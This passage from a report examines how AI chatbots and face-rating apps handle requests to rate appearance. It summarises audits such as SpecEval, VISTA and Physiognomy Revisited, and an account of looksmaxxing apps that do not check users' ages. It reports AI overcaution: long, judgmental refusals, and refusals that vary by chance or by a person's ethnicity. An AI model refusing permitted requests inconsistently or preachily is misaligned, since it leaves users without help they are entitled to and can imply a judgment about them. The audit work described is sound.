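Judge models from three companies gave fairly similar average scores, which is some evidence that they weren't lenient toward their own answers. The judges were sometimes too strict. One OpenAI rule required models to respond to immediate danger with a disclaimer and generic advice, and the judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule, since the instructions were meant to save a life. The researchers also chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad answers, so failure rates in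 everyday use are probably lower.

*SpecEval* does not test appearance photos, but its closest result is about how models refuse requests. OpenAI's rules called for short refusals without preaching, and GPT-4.1 did well on this, while most models from other companies did badly. Claude's refusals were often long and could seem judgmental.

### Refusals that change with the photo

No published audit seems to have tested whether chatbots follow their developers' rules when asked to rate bodies or estimate weight from uploaded photos. Studies with other aims show how unevenly models refuse questions about people in pictures.

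Some models declined to rate faces in early trials by Grandas and colleagues. After the researchers changed their set-up, the models refused only 10 of 6,324 requests. All 10 refusals came from Claude and concerned three faces. Claude was asked to rate each face six times. It refused 10 of the 18 requests about those three and rated the same photos in the other eight, so it wasn't applying a fixed rule.

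*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found similar inconsistency when it asked models to alter photos of people. It made each request five times under identical conditions, and GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied. An audit that asks once about each photo could therefore count a rule as kept or broken largely by chance. GPT's refusal rates also differed between requests that mentioned "gay" and comparable ones that mentioned "straight".

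In *VISTA* (2026), six models answered questions about photographed people from five ethnic groups, and how often two of them refused depended on the person's ethnicity. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the time for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people, and Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time for Asian people and 35% for Black people. The other four refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. These are older models, and the questions didn't ask for attractiveness ratings. But if a chatbot refused ratings as unevenly, a user could mistake a refusal for a comment on their looks when it had more to do with their ethnicity.

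An auditor could test the rules for teenagers without using any child's photo. They could upload the same picture of a consenting adult from two accounts, one registered to a 15-year-old and the other to a 35-year-old. If the account's age determines the rules, the chatbot should treat the two uploads differently.

### Face-rating apps

Apps built only to rate faces may not use a big chatbot company's model. Umax and LooksMax AI were already popular when Fortune (2024) wrote about them. Umax's founder claimed over a billion social media impressions, helped by users who showed their scores in videos about improving their looks.

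Austria (2026), a nurse, describes trying those two apps and a third, PSL, in *A Looksmaxxing App Promised I Could Be Hot in 90 Days*, an opinion piece for MedPage Today. None of them meaningfully checked his age. They photographed his face but would not show him a score until he paid for a subscription. One promised to make him "top-tier attractive" in 90 days. Before assessing him, each app showed examples of success, mostly symmetrical faces with fair skin and light eyes.

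If such an app runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI can audit it and cut off its access. If it runs on its own model or one that anybody can download, OpenAI's rules don't apply. Apple and Google can still set age ratings and remove apps from their stores, but a rating website doesn't need to be listed in either one.
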